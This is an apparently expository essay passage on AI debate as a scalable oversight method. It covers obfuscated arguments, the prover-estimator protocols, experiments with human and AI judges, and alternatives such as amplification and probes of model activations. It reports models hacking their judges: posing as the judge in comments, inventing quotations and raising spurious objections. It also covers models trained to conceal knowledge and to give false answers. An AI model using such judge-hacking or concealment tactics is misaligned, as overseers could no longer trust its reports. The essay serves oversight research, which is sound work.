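1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward that is more likely the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
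2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The protocol draws random truth values from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs the other way.
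5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that. The stakes rise each round, and in the last one a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, with exactly one false. His estimates are consistent. Alice now picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If the judge rules on it next, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average she can't profit from a flaw she can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the general case, Bob always has a strategy that makes his probabilities almost indistinguishable from the truth to Alice, and that this strategy needs not much more computation than Alice uses.

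Now suppose the claim is true and Alice is honest, but her argument has 100 steps that all have to be right. Bob can lie and say that the claim is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be correct. His answer about the conclusion is completely false, but his estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. Alice knows that every step is correct, but she gains very little by proving any one of them.

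The stability condition rules out such arguments. A split into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever the probability of error in each subclaim is at most ε, the probability that these errors change the answer to the main claim is at most ρ times ε. For 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds did. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If Bob lies completely about this claim, his estimate for at least one study has to be off by 25 percentage points, and Alice can pick that study. If he keeps lying, his error can shrink by at most a factor of four each round, but the stakes quadruple each round, so he never gains by lying.

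Completeness therefore requires stability, because an honest Alice can't be sure of her reward without it. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, because Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not Alice's argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, with one exception. Alice can make an unstable argument stable by settling each claim by a vote across many independent pieces of evidence, but if the pieces aren't independent, safety suffers too, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are.

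Of the judge's three options, prover-estimator debate mostly leads to rejection, because Bob wins when neither side can find a flaw. If all the unsettled proposals in the invented example depended on delicate arguments, the 80 bad ones would lose on average, but Alice wouldn't be assured of winning with the 450 good ones. The theorem guarantees that lying isn't a winning strategy, but the judge could still reject true claims that she would have accepted on her own, so the theorem doesn't establish the fallback claim.

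Soundness holds on average over many questions, so the payoff can favour the wrong side on a particular one. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds him. The bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. With ten subclaims that factor is about a billion, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims.

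On the other hand, developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked, since the payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't produce stable arguments that she understands. This partly meets the first condition of the fallback claim, that somebody notices when debate has failed, though the judge still wouldn't know which individual debates to distrust. The signal is also faint, because with a ρ of 4 and a depth of five, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/4,096, out of a maximum of 1.

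### How much the 2025 result changes

Barnes was impressed by the technical achievement. But in an online discussion of the result she wrote that it shouldn't be "a substantial update" about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She had always thought of obfuscation as a problem about completeness, of telling good arguments from obfuscated ones. Nobody had claimed that a judge couldn't get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. As far as she could see, the new protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, and she found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. (The paper still has that title, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim in the abstract only to "mitigate" the problem.)

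Somebody replied that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments probably hadn't realised that these arguments threatened only completeness, and that the result should be significant news to them. They also wondered whether Barnes's real objection was that the proof shows only that an efficient Bob exists.

Barnes is right where the fallback claim is concerned. The physics arguments that caused trouble in 2020 had many steps that all needed to be right, and a judge who discards such arguments also discards the honest ones. But the protocol does more than ignore everything suspicious, because it lets honest debaters win with stable arguments that are too long for anyone to write out in full, which doubly-efficient debate can't do.

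How useful that is depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought that constructing an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary claim might be harder than her 2020 recipe suggests. But she also cited Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text. Such a model may translate a sentence correctly and still have no compact argument for its translation that a person could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that questions will divide neatly into mathematical claims, for which debaters can give machine-checked proofs, and claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence, for which they can use debate. They leave open whether the questions that matter divide this way.

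### The 2026 protocol and its limit

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, removed several of these limitations in October 2026. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then respond without knowing which subclaim is false. He can either show that the answer is too sensitive to small errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

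To choose a subclaim, Bob gives each one a weight of zero or more. For every set of subclaims whose reversal would change Alice's answer, the weights must add up to at least 1. Bob uses the weights with the smallest possible total. This total is ρ, the same number as in the stability condition, and it measures how sensitive the argument is. Bob then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting her false subclaims would change it, so their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

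Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers don't support it, and a random pick from the 66 has about a one in four chance of finding one. If she instead says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistaken paper would remove the majority, and ρ is 50. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, even if all 50 papers do support the claim.

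If ρ is at most 4 and there are five rounds, a single debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Repeating the debate about 4,700 times raises this to 99%. By comparison, the full tree, with 99 branches at each level, has about 9.5 billion leaves. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol's holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

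They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only through questions and answers. If an argument has *d* levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, verifying it requires a number of judgements proportional to ρ^*d*. The argument for F with ten splits has a ρ of 2 at each level, since both claims in every pair must be true, so ρ^*d* is 1,024. To be right 90% of the time, a judge would have to check at least 820 of the 1,024 leaves, even if she could see the entire tree and had an honest Bob helping her.

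This bound is the best support so far for the premise that nobody will find anything much better than debate, but it supports only part of that premise. It applies to a given way of splitting up the question, and a different argument for the same conclusion may be less sensitive. The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box. In other areas of computer science, protocols become much more powerful when they can use the internal structure of the computation they are checking. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to carry over to human judgement, because it would practically require reading the code that implements that judgement, but they don't rule out that some weaker assumption would help.

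The sensitivity test could also give the fallback claim a way to recognise which debates to set aside, which it has lacked. An argument's sensitivity can be calculated, so the judge doesn't have to take Bob's word for it. Developers could send arguments that are too sensitive to a judge who hasn't heard the debate, instead of counting them as losses for Alice, as the protocol does. But this would weaken soundness. A debater with a bad proposal would almost certainly lose with a stable argument, but could now get a 30% chance of approval by deliberately offering a sensitive one. If this happened with all 100 bad proposals in the example, and the 450 settled good ones had stable arguments, the judges would approve 765 good proposals and 30 bad ones. That is no worse than having no debate. Under the protocol's rule, with enough repetitions, they would approve 450 good proposals and almost no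 bad ones.

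## Experiments comparing debate with simpler oversight

Many experiments have measured how accurate judges are after a debate. None of those discussed here tests the fallback claim directly, because none separates obfuscated debates from the others. But they do compare debate with simpler methods on other questions, and the result depends heavily on which simpler method the researchers chose.

Most studies compare debate with direct judgement, where the judge answers alone, or with consultancy, where one AI adviser argues for an answer unopposed. Researchers usually make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a judge gets 70% of two-option questions right on her own but believes whatever an adviser tells her. She will score 50% in consultancy. If she scores 60% with debate, then debate is ten points better than consultancy but ten points worse than direct judgement.

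*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the experiments in which debate beat consultancy used this fifty-fifty assignment. Consultancy also becomes an easier baseline to beat as AI systems improve. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, an earlier study found that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and so become less accurate.

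### The early experiments

The first studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, while the judge saw only short quotations from it. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one- and two-turn debates between people did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that longer debates worked better than consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

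Hiding the text from the judge mattered a great deal. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others extended the experiments to mathematics, code, logic and images, including tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but by less. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises this work as showing that debate without hidden information did not significantly beat asking the weak judge alone. Some of debate's early success probably came from debaters finding the right passage for a judge who couldn't look for it, which is help that nobody can give a judge facing an obfuscated argument.

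Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate QuALITY questions against copies of themselves, and judges became more accurate. The strongest baseline was double consultancy, in which two advisers argue opposing sides without answering each other. A judge may therefore get much of the benefit of debate simply from hearing both sides.

### Human judges

Debate has done fairly well with human judges in recent studies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% among those who followed an AI debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who talked to a single AI consultant.

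*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Under consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

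Debate beat both direct judgement and consultancy here, but the debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than chance. If developers had used these verdicts as a training signal, about 42% of the verdicts would have rewarded the wrong side. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by their confidence, worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

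The fallback claim requires that judges can tell when a debate has misled them, and the same data offer some evidence on this. Across the debate and group-deliberation experiments, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. High confidence is therefore a useful signal, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, and a quarter of those were wrong.

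People also respond to how a debater argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used one of four rhetorical tricks: jargon, padding, logical fallacies, or leaning on whatever the judge had heard first. On average, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

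Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary attempt at manipulation might be less effective. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge. The study compared manipulated debates with plain ones, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better by reading the story themselves.

### Cases where the judge did better alone

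Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges, and asked each for an answer before and after. The results for judges with no instructions about what to believe were:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | −1.5 |
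| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant, though two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also got worse. Gemma is the clearest case of debate doing worse than direct judgement, because its accuracy fell from almost three-quarters to slightly below chance.

In other runs, the researchers told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. GPT-4o gained seven points from debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about one each. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 52.27% to 50.75%, which could easily be noise. It fell by a similar amount when the question after the debate was about a related subject. The three small models lost between 8.2 and 11.0 points on average, depending on how the researchers instilled the belief.

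Claude Sonnet 4's results as a judge show how much the baseline matters. With no instructed beliefs, it was right about 85% of the time before hearing any arguments, 78.95% after a debate and 76.56% after a consultancy. A study that used only consultancy as its baseline could truthfully report that debate was no worse, even though the judge was less accurate after a debate than before it.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 to study why debate helps some judges and not others. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, a consultant chose its own answer and defended it, which is a fairer comparison than making it lie half the time. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives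 equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

Debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better at spotting wrong solutions than the judge was when shown only the solution. The judge's score also ended up within three points of the critic's, so debate probably beat direct judgement there as well. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions, and all of it came from the critic's first message rather than later rounds of rebuttal.

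In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B had independently checked the solution 67–82% of the time under consultancy, but only 16–31% under debate. Checking less didn't measurably lower its score, but it could do harm in an obfuscated debate, where the critic has nothing specific to offer and the judge most needs to reason independently. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems and, in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability.

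Debate also has stronger alternatives than ordinary consultancy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two AI advisers who disagree cooperate to settle the question instead of trying to win. The judges were weak, answering only 11–26% of questions correctly on their own. The cooperative method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, and its advantage was most consistent for the weakest judges. In one setting, which used multiple-choice questions from the very difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, double consultancy beat both methods, scoring 57–58%.

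### When the debaters get stronger

A comparison made today may not hold for more capable systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and rated both with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. They fitted curves for four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code, and a wargame. They then studied how well oversight would work in a chain where each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the next overseer.

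As Elasky and colleagues summarise the results, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in Elo score, but all the success rates fell as the overseen system got stronger. This is some support for debate, but the games are different tasks, so the ranking doesn't show that debate would beat another method at the same task. Debate could also stay ahead of the other methods at every level of capability while becoming steadily less reliable.

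### Training against the judge

In most of these experiments, researchers did not train the debaters to win. This matters because a model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as judge hacking. If training has the same effect under direct judgement, then comparing trained debaters with direct judgement of an untrained model is unfair to debate.

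*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) compares debate with a simpler baseline. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation, not for training.

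In the baseline, the judge's ratings kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then declined. The model learned, among other things, to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the real answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the baseline's peak.

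The two-point difference between the peaks is small. As Kenton and colleagues stress, the decline after the baseline's peak matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. This result is the best experimental evidence for the comparative defence. Direct judgement deteriorated under training and debate held up much better, even though direct judgement looks safe when nobody is trying to fool the judge.

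The critic hacked the judge as well. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that the accuracy of the solutions then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even so, critics used bold type and capitals, and told the judge that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. An extra round in which the first model could reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

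Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. But a critic limited to 150 words can't explain a subtle error in a long argument. Debate did better than direct judgement partly because of this limit, which would also make some flaws harder to expose.

In a concurrent study that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found more serious judge hacking. They also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

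Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse, because training only requires good solutions to earn more than bad ones on average. Suppose harsh critics lead a judge to accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton similarly accept that the critic in their protocol may lie as long as the answers improve, because developers would deploy only the model's first answer. But developers who used the judge in this example to approve proposals would reject 70% of the good ones. Whether debate is "no worse" can therefore depend on whether it is used to train a system or to check its work.

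It isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued, and a smaller open model judged. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that untrained critics did no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Arcadia's main experiments covered only 28 questions, and its selection method optimises against the judge much less than full training does, so Kenton's result is probably the better guide to what developers would see.

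Arcadia also found that, on mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean, the simpler method of letting the model think longer before answering worked better than using the same amount of text for a debate. Adding a round of rebuttal to the Lean debates lowered accuracy.

### Known answers and unlocatable flaws

Almost all of these studies use questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise tell whether the judge was right. An argument can still contain a flaw that nobody can locate when the answer is known, as in the RSA-2048 example, where both debaters know that the number is composite. So researchers could study obfuscation with known answers if they chose suitable questions.

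The experiments have mostly used questions that are unsuitable for testing how debate handles obfuscated arguments. A critic can expose a wrong answer by quoting a line of the story, giving an input on which the program fails, or pointing to a puzzle grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. The critic may need skill to find the error, but can then easily show it to the judge. Short debates also leave little room for a long argument with one bad step. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the protocol doesn't match the structure that the theory assumes. If so, we can learn very little from their gains about how debate performs when obfuscation occurs.

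Arcadia's critics came a little closer to the problem of obfuscation. To reduce costs, they were given no hidden space to reason before writing, so a critic would often allege several flaws, find that they weren't real, and only then identify a real one. The researchers report that by this point the judge was very suspicious of the critic. This isn't obfuscation, because the critics could find the real flaws, but it suggests how badly a critic may do when it can tell that an answer is wrong, or probably wrong, but can't immediately explain why.

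In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol designed to withstand obfuscation. They used QuALITY questions and small Llama models of one to eight billion parameters. Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate nearly all its probabilities were close to 50%. The prover often broke claims into barely related subclaims. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the protocol. Their debates were too shallow for much obfuscation to arise, and they didn't measure it. The result mainly adds to the doubt about whether training would find the strategies the proof relies on.

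Good average results could also hide a failure on obfuscated questions, just as an average hid a loss in Carro and colleagues' data. When they told GPT-5.2 what to believe, its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.5% after debate. But when the belief was false, accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, and a large improvement in the other half of the cases offset this loss.

Guan and Hou propose testing debate on deep arguments with hidden errors, where checking some branches takes far more work than checking others. To test the fallback claim, researchers would also have to record whether the critic could say where the error was, and have a second judge answer the same questions without hearing the debates.

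## Whether any other method handles flaws that cannot be located

If debate handles obfuscated arguments no worse than its alternatives do, that may only be because no method works on them. One objection to the comparative defence is that it lets a defender keep comparing debate with other methods without admitting that developers have no method that works. Whether this objection is right depends partly on what information the models have.

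In the debate about the two pipes, Barnes knew that the dishonest conclusion was false but couldn't find the mistake in the argument for it. A judge who knew what Barnes really believed would have got the right answer without anyone finding the mistake. Telling her so wouldn't have been enough, because a dishonest debater can also claim to know that the other side is wrong. A method that works here has to reveal what a debater believes in a way that a liar can't imitate.

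Sometimes no model knows that a conclusion is false, and then no method of eliciting what models know can reveal the error. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. During those years, a completely honest expert would have vouched for them.

Barnes and Christiano were mainly worried about a model that foresees the bad consequences of a plan and recommends it anyway. As Barnes told Filan, debate won't help with a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are. But developers who rely on AI research also need protection from models' ignorance, because a flawed argument that a new training process is safe can do just as much damage if every model believes it.

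### Amplification

Amplification can go wrong on RSA-2048 without any dishonesty, even though nobody in it is trying to win, as they are in debate. Suppose a person splits the question of whether the number has prime factors into whether it has any below X and any above X. The model can't find a factor in either range. If it answers "none that I can find" twice, the person may conclude that there are none. If she instead asks whether a primality test reports that the number is composite, and whether the proof behind the test is correct, the model can answer both questions.

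She would probably notice which split was bad in an example this simple, but in a large tree of questions about an unfamiliar subject, good and bad splits could look equally reasonable.

Asking the model for probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the answers depend on each other. Barnes and Christiano ran into this in their debates. If a debater knows only that two claims can't both be true, and says that each is 50% likely, her answers leave out the conflict between them. Barnes and Christiano therefore required each answer to take the opponent's earlier answers as given, so that the second claim gets 0% once the first is granted. In basic amplification, separate copies of the model answer the subquestions without seeing the rest of the tree, so they can't follow this rule.

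In the argument for F with 1,024 leaves, each copy can correctly report a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that its own leaf is true. If the person multiplies these chances as though they were independent, she gets a 37% chance that F is true, although the model had already determined that F is false. Developers would then train the next model to give the worse answer. She could ask the model about F directly, but she was using amplification because she had no reason to trust its direct answers.

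The people who said that amplification shares debate's weakness had no particular preference for debate. Barnes told Filan that she mostly didn't expect developers to train AI systems with debate, and she thought Christiano didn't either. They expected something closer to amplification, but studied debate because it was easier to work with. In her view, the two methods had "basically the same set of limitations".

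Amplification can help when no single model knows the answer, because a team of copies can work out things that one copy can't. But this requires splitting the question well, and the method provides no way to tell whether a split is good.

### Imitative generalisation

Barnes and Christiano assume that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. Debate is designed to check reasoning. An expert who distrusts an argument because similar ones have gone wrong before is generalising from data, and that distrust is very hard to defend in a debate. According to Barnes, an honest debater would have to say how well her rule of thumb had worked on each half of the cases she had seen, and invite her opponent to dispute one of the halves. Neither debater would remember the data well enough to continue.

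Christiano's proposal for this kind of knowledge is imitative generalisation, also known as learning the prior. Barnes explained it to Filan with photographs of dogs. Suppose developers want to use a set of labelled photographs to label a new set. Every husky in the labelled set is on snow, but some huskies in the new set are on grass. An ordinary network may learn to label any photograph containing snow "husky", because this rule fits the labelled set perfectly. The people available to help know roughly what dogs are but nothing about breeds.

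With imitative generalisation, the developers search for the best book of instructions for labelling dogs. They score each book on how plausible people find it and how accurately people label the training photographs when they follow it. A book that describes huskies as big, fluffy and wolf-like does no better on these photographs than one that says to look for snow, but people find it much more plausible, so the developers choose it. People then use it to label some of the new photographs, and the developers train a network to imitate them. The network never has to work out for itself what a husky on grass looks like, and people can check any of its labels.

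The scoring follows Bayes' rule, so strong enough evidence can overcome people's first impressions. Suppose people initially find one book 1,000 times more plausible than another, but the less plausible book makes them twice as confident in the correct label of each photograph. After ten photographs, the evidence favours the less plausible book by a factor of 1,024, which is enough to give it the higher score.

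In a physics debate, the book might record that arguments from energy are right more often than arguments from forces on a certain kind of problem. An honest debater could then cite the book to justify suspecting an argument without finding its flaw. This would help when a model has learned from experience that a conclusion is false, but not when the data contain no relevant lesson.

The main difficulty is writing the book. Barnes's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A text containing everything it has learned would be far too inefficient to produce, and people wouldn't understand it. A very short book could also tell people to copy the output of a large neural network. It would score perfectly on the training data, but people would still have to trust the network.

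One alternative is a network with notes on what each part does. If a note said a part detected pointed ears when it actually detected boats, people relying on the note would mislabel the dogs, and the score would fall. But producing such notes for a large network would require solving much of interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally.

Barnes told Filan in 2021 that she didn't think they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", although one could describe completely impractical versions that would do roughly the right thing. None of the later work discussed here offers a practical version either.

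### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers can also try to read a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This can't locate an obfuscated flaw, but it might reveal that the debater defending F doesn't believe F.

Eliciting latent knowledge is the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the central distinction, which Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. Given an obfuscated argument, a human simulator would say it looked fine. Both give the same answers to questions that people can check reliably, so developers can't tell from success on those questions which one they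 have.

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations and predicts, for example, whether a statement is true. Early results were encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2024) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes still recovered the correct answers, even on problems harder than those used to train them.

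In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, then had an auditor try to guess the fact. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. According to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme, prefill attacks worked best. In these, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Techniques that read the model's internals also helped consistently, but less.

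The models in that study withheld knowledge because the researchers had trained them to. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied a more natural example: Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models, for instance, often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. When the researchers asked a censored model to classify its own answers as true or false, it did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and needed less compute. But none of the techniques for eliciting honest answers eliminated all the false ones.

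This is good evidence that a model can produce a falsehood while representing the truth. But the truths were facts that the models had learned from text and that the researchers could look up. A model defending the false conclusion of a new and complicated argument may not represent as clearly that the conclusion is false.

The experiment closest to Barnes's situation is in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether its written reasoning was correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.95, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen correct piece of reasoning above a randomly chosen wrong one 95% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.59. When the reasoning was wrong, the models still rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on average, compared with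 4.87 when it was right.

So the activations contained a strong sign of error that was almost completely hidden in the text. The researchers couldn't use this signal to correct the reasoning, but a judge deciding only whether to accept the conclusion doesn't need a correction. However, the signal may partly reflect how difficult the problem is for the model, so a judge who relied on a probe for it could also reject an honest argument on a difficult subject.

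### How good a probe would have to be

The invented example of 1,000 proposals, 900 of them good, gives a rough idea of how accurate a probe must be to beat debate. In that example, debate leaves 450 good and 80 bad proposals unsettled. Suppose the probe's readings for good and bad proposals are normally distributed with the same spread, and developers set the threshold so that the probe is equally accurate on both. A probe with a score of 0.95 is then right about 88% of the time, and one with a score of 0.75 about 68% of the time.

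| Method | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 70% right | 630 | 30 |
| Debate, with the judge deciding unsettled proposals alone | 765 | 24 |
| Probe scoring 0.95, no debate | 790 | 12 |
| Debate, with that probe deciding unsettled proposals | 845 | 10 |
| Probe scoring 0.75, no debate | 615 | 32 |

The better probe beats debate in both columns, although using both methods is better still. The weaker probe does slightly worse than the judge alone. If developers can choose the threshold freely, a probe needs a score of about 0.89 to match debate in both columns. The comparison therefore depends on whether probes stay accurate on questions for which people can't supply the right answers.

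Recent tests of whether other methods can handle flaws that cannot be located are discouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests probes and prompting methods that use either no labels or labels from a much easier task. One of them, contrast-consistent search, takes a question about whether a claim is true, adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two copies get confident, opposite readings. The direction it finds reflects a yes-or-no distinction that the model represents, but that distinction may not be between true and false.

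Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the researchers added a note to maths problems saying that some character agreed with a solution. The methods were also meant to classify political statements by factual correctness, but all except one group of probes followed political leaning more closely. A probe could fail on an obfuscated argument in the same way if the activations represent what a person would believe more prominently than what is true.

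Bad examples may also be too rare to learn from. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, at least 99% of which were safe, and tested whether they could tell safe sequences from malicious ones. Methods trained on these sequences never scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a large model but 0.67 with a small one.

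Elicitation could still help when no model knows the answer, by revealing that the model is unsure. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no agreed answer. All the methods, including some that scored above 0.8 on the maths, produced roughly the same confidence for the value judgements as for the maths. A developer using them would have trouble telling a model's knowledge from its guesses.

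Canavan and colleagues used only some of the available methods, and they acknowledge that some of their datasets are artificial. They also didn't study models that deliberately interfere with elicitation. This could matter if developers used a probe's readings as a reward, because training might then favour activations that score well on the probe, much as it favours arguments that satisfy a judge.

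A more ambitious approach is to train a second language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about the first one's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) recounts earlier findings that oracles can recover information that is absent from the first model's input text. It also reports that training an oracle further on a model with a secret can give it a blind spot for particular concepts instead of helping it read that model better. An oracle could therefore work well in general and still miss the one belief that the judge needs.

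### Training on questions that people can check

Developers could also train a model to answer truthfully on questions people can check, then ask it whether F is true. If its truthfulness extends to questions people can't check, it will answer no, and nobody has to find the flaw.

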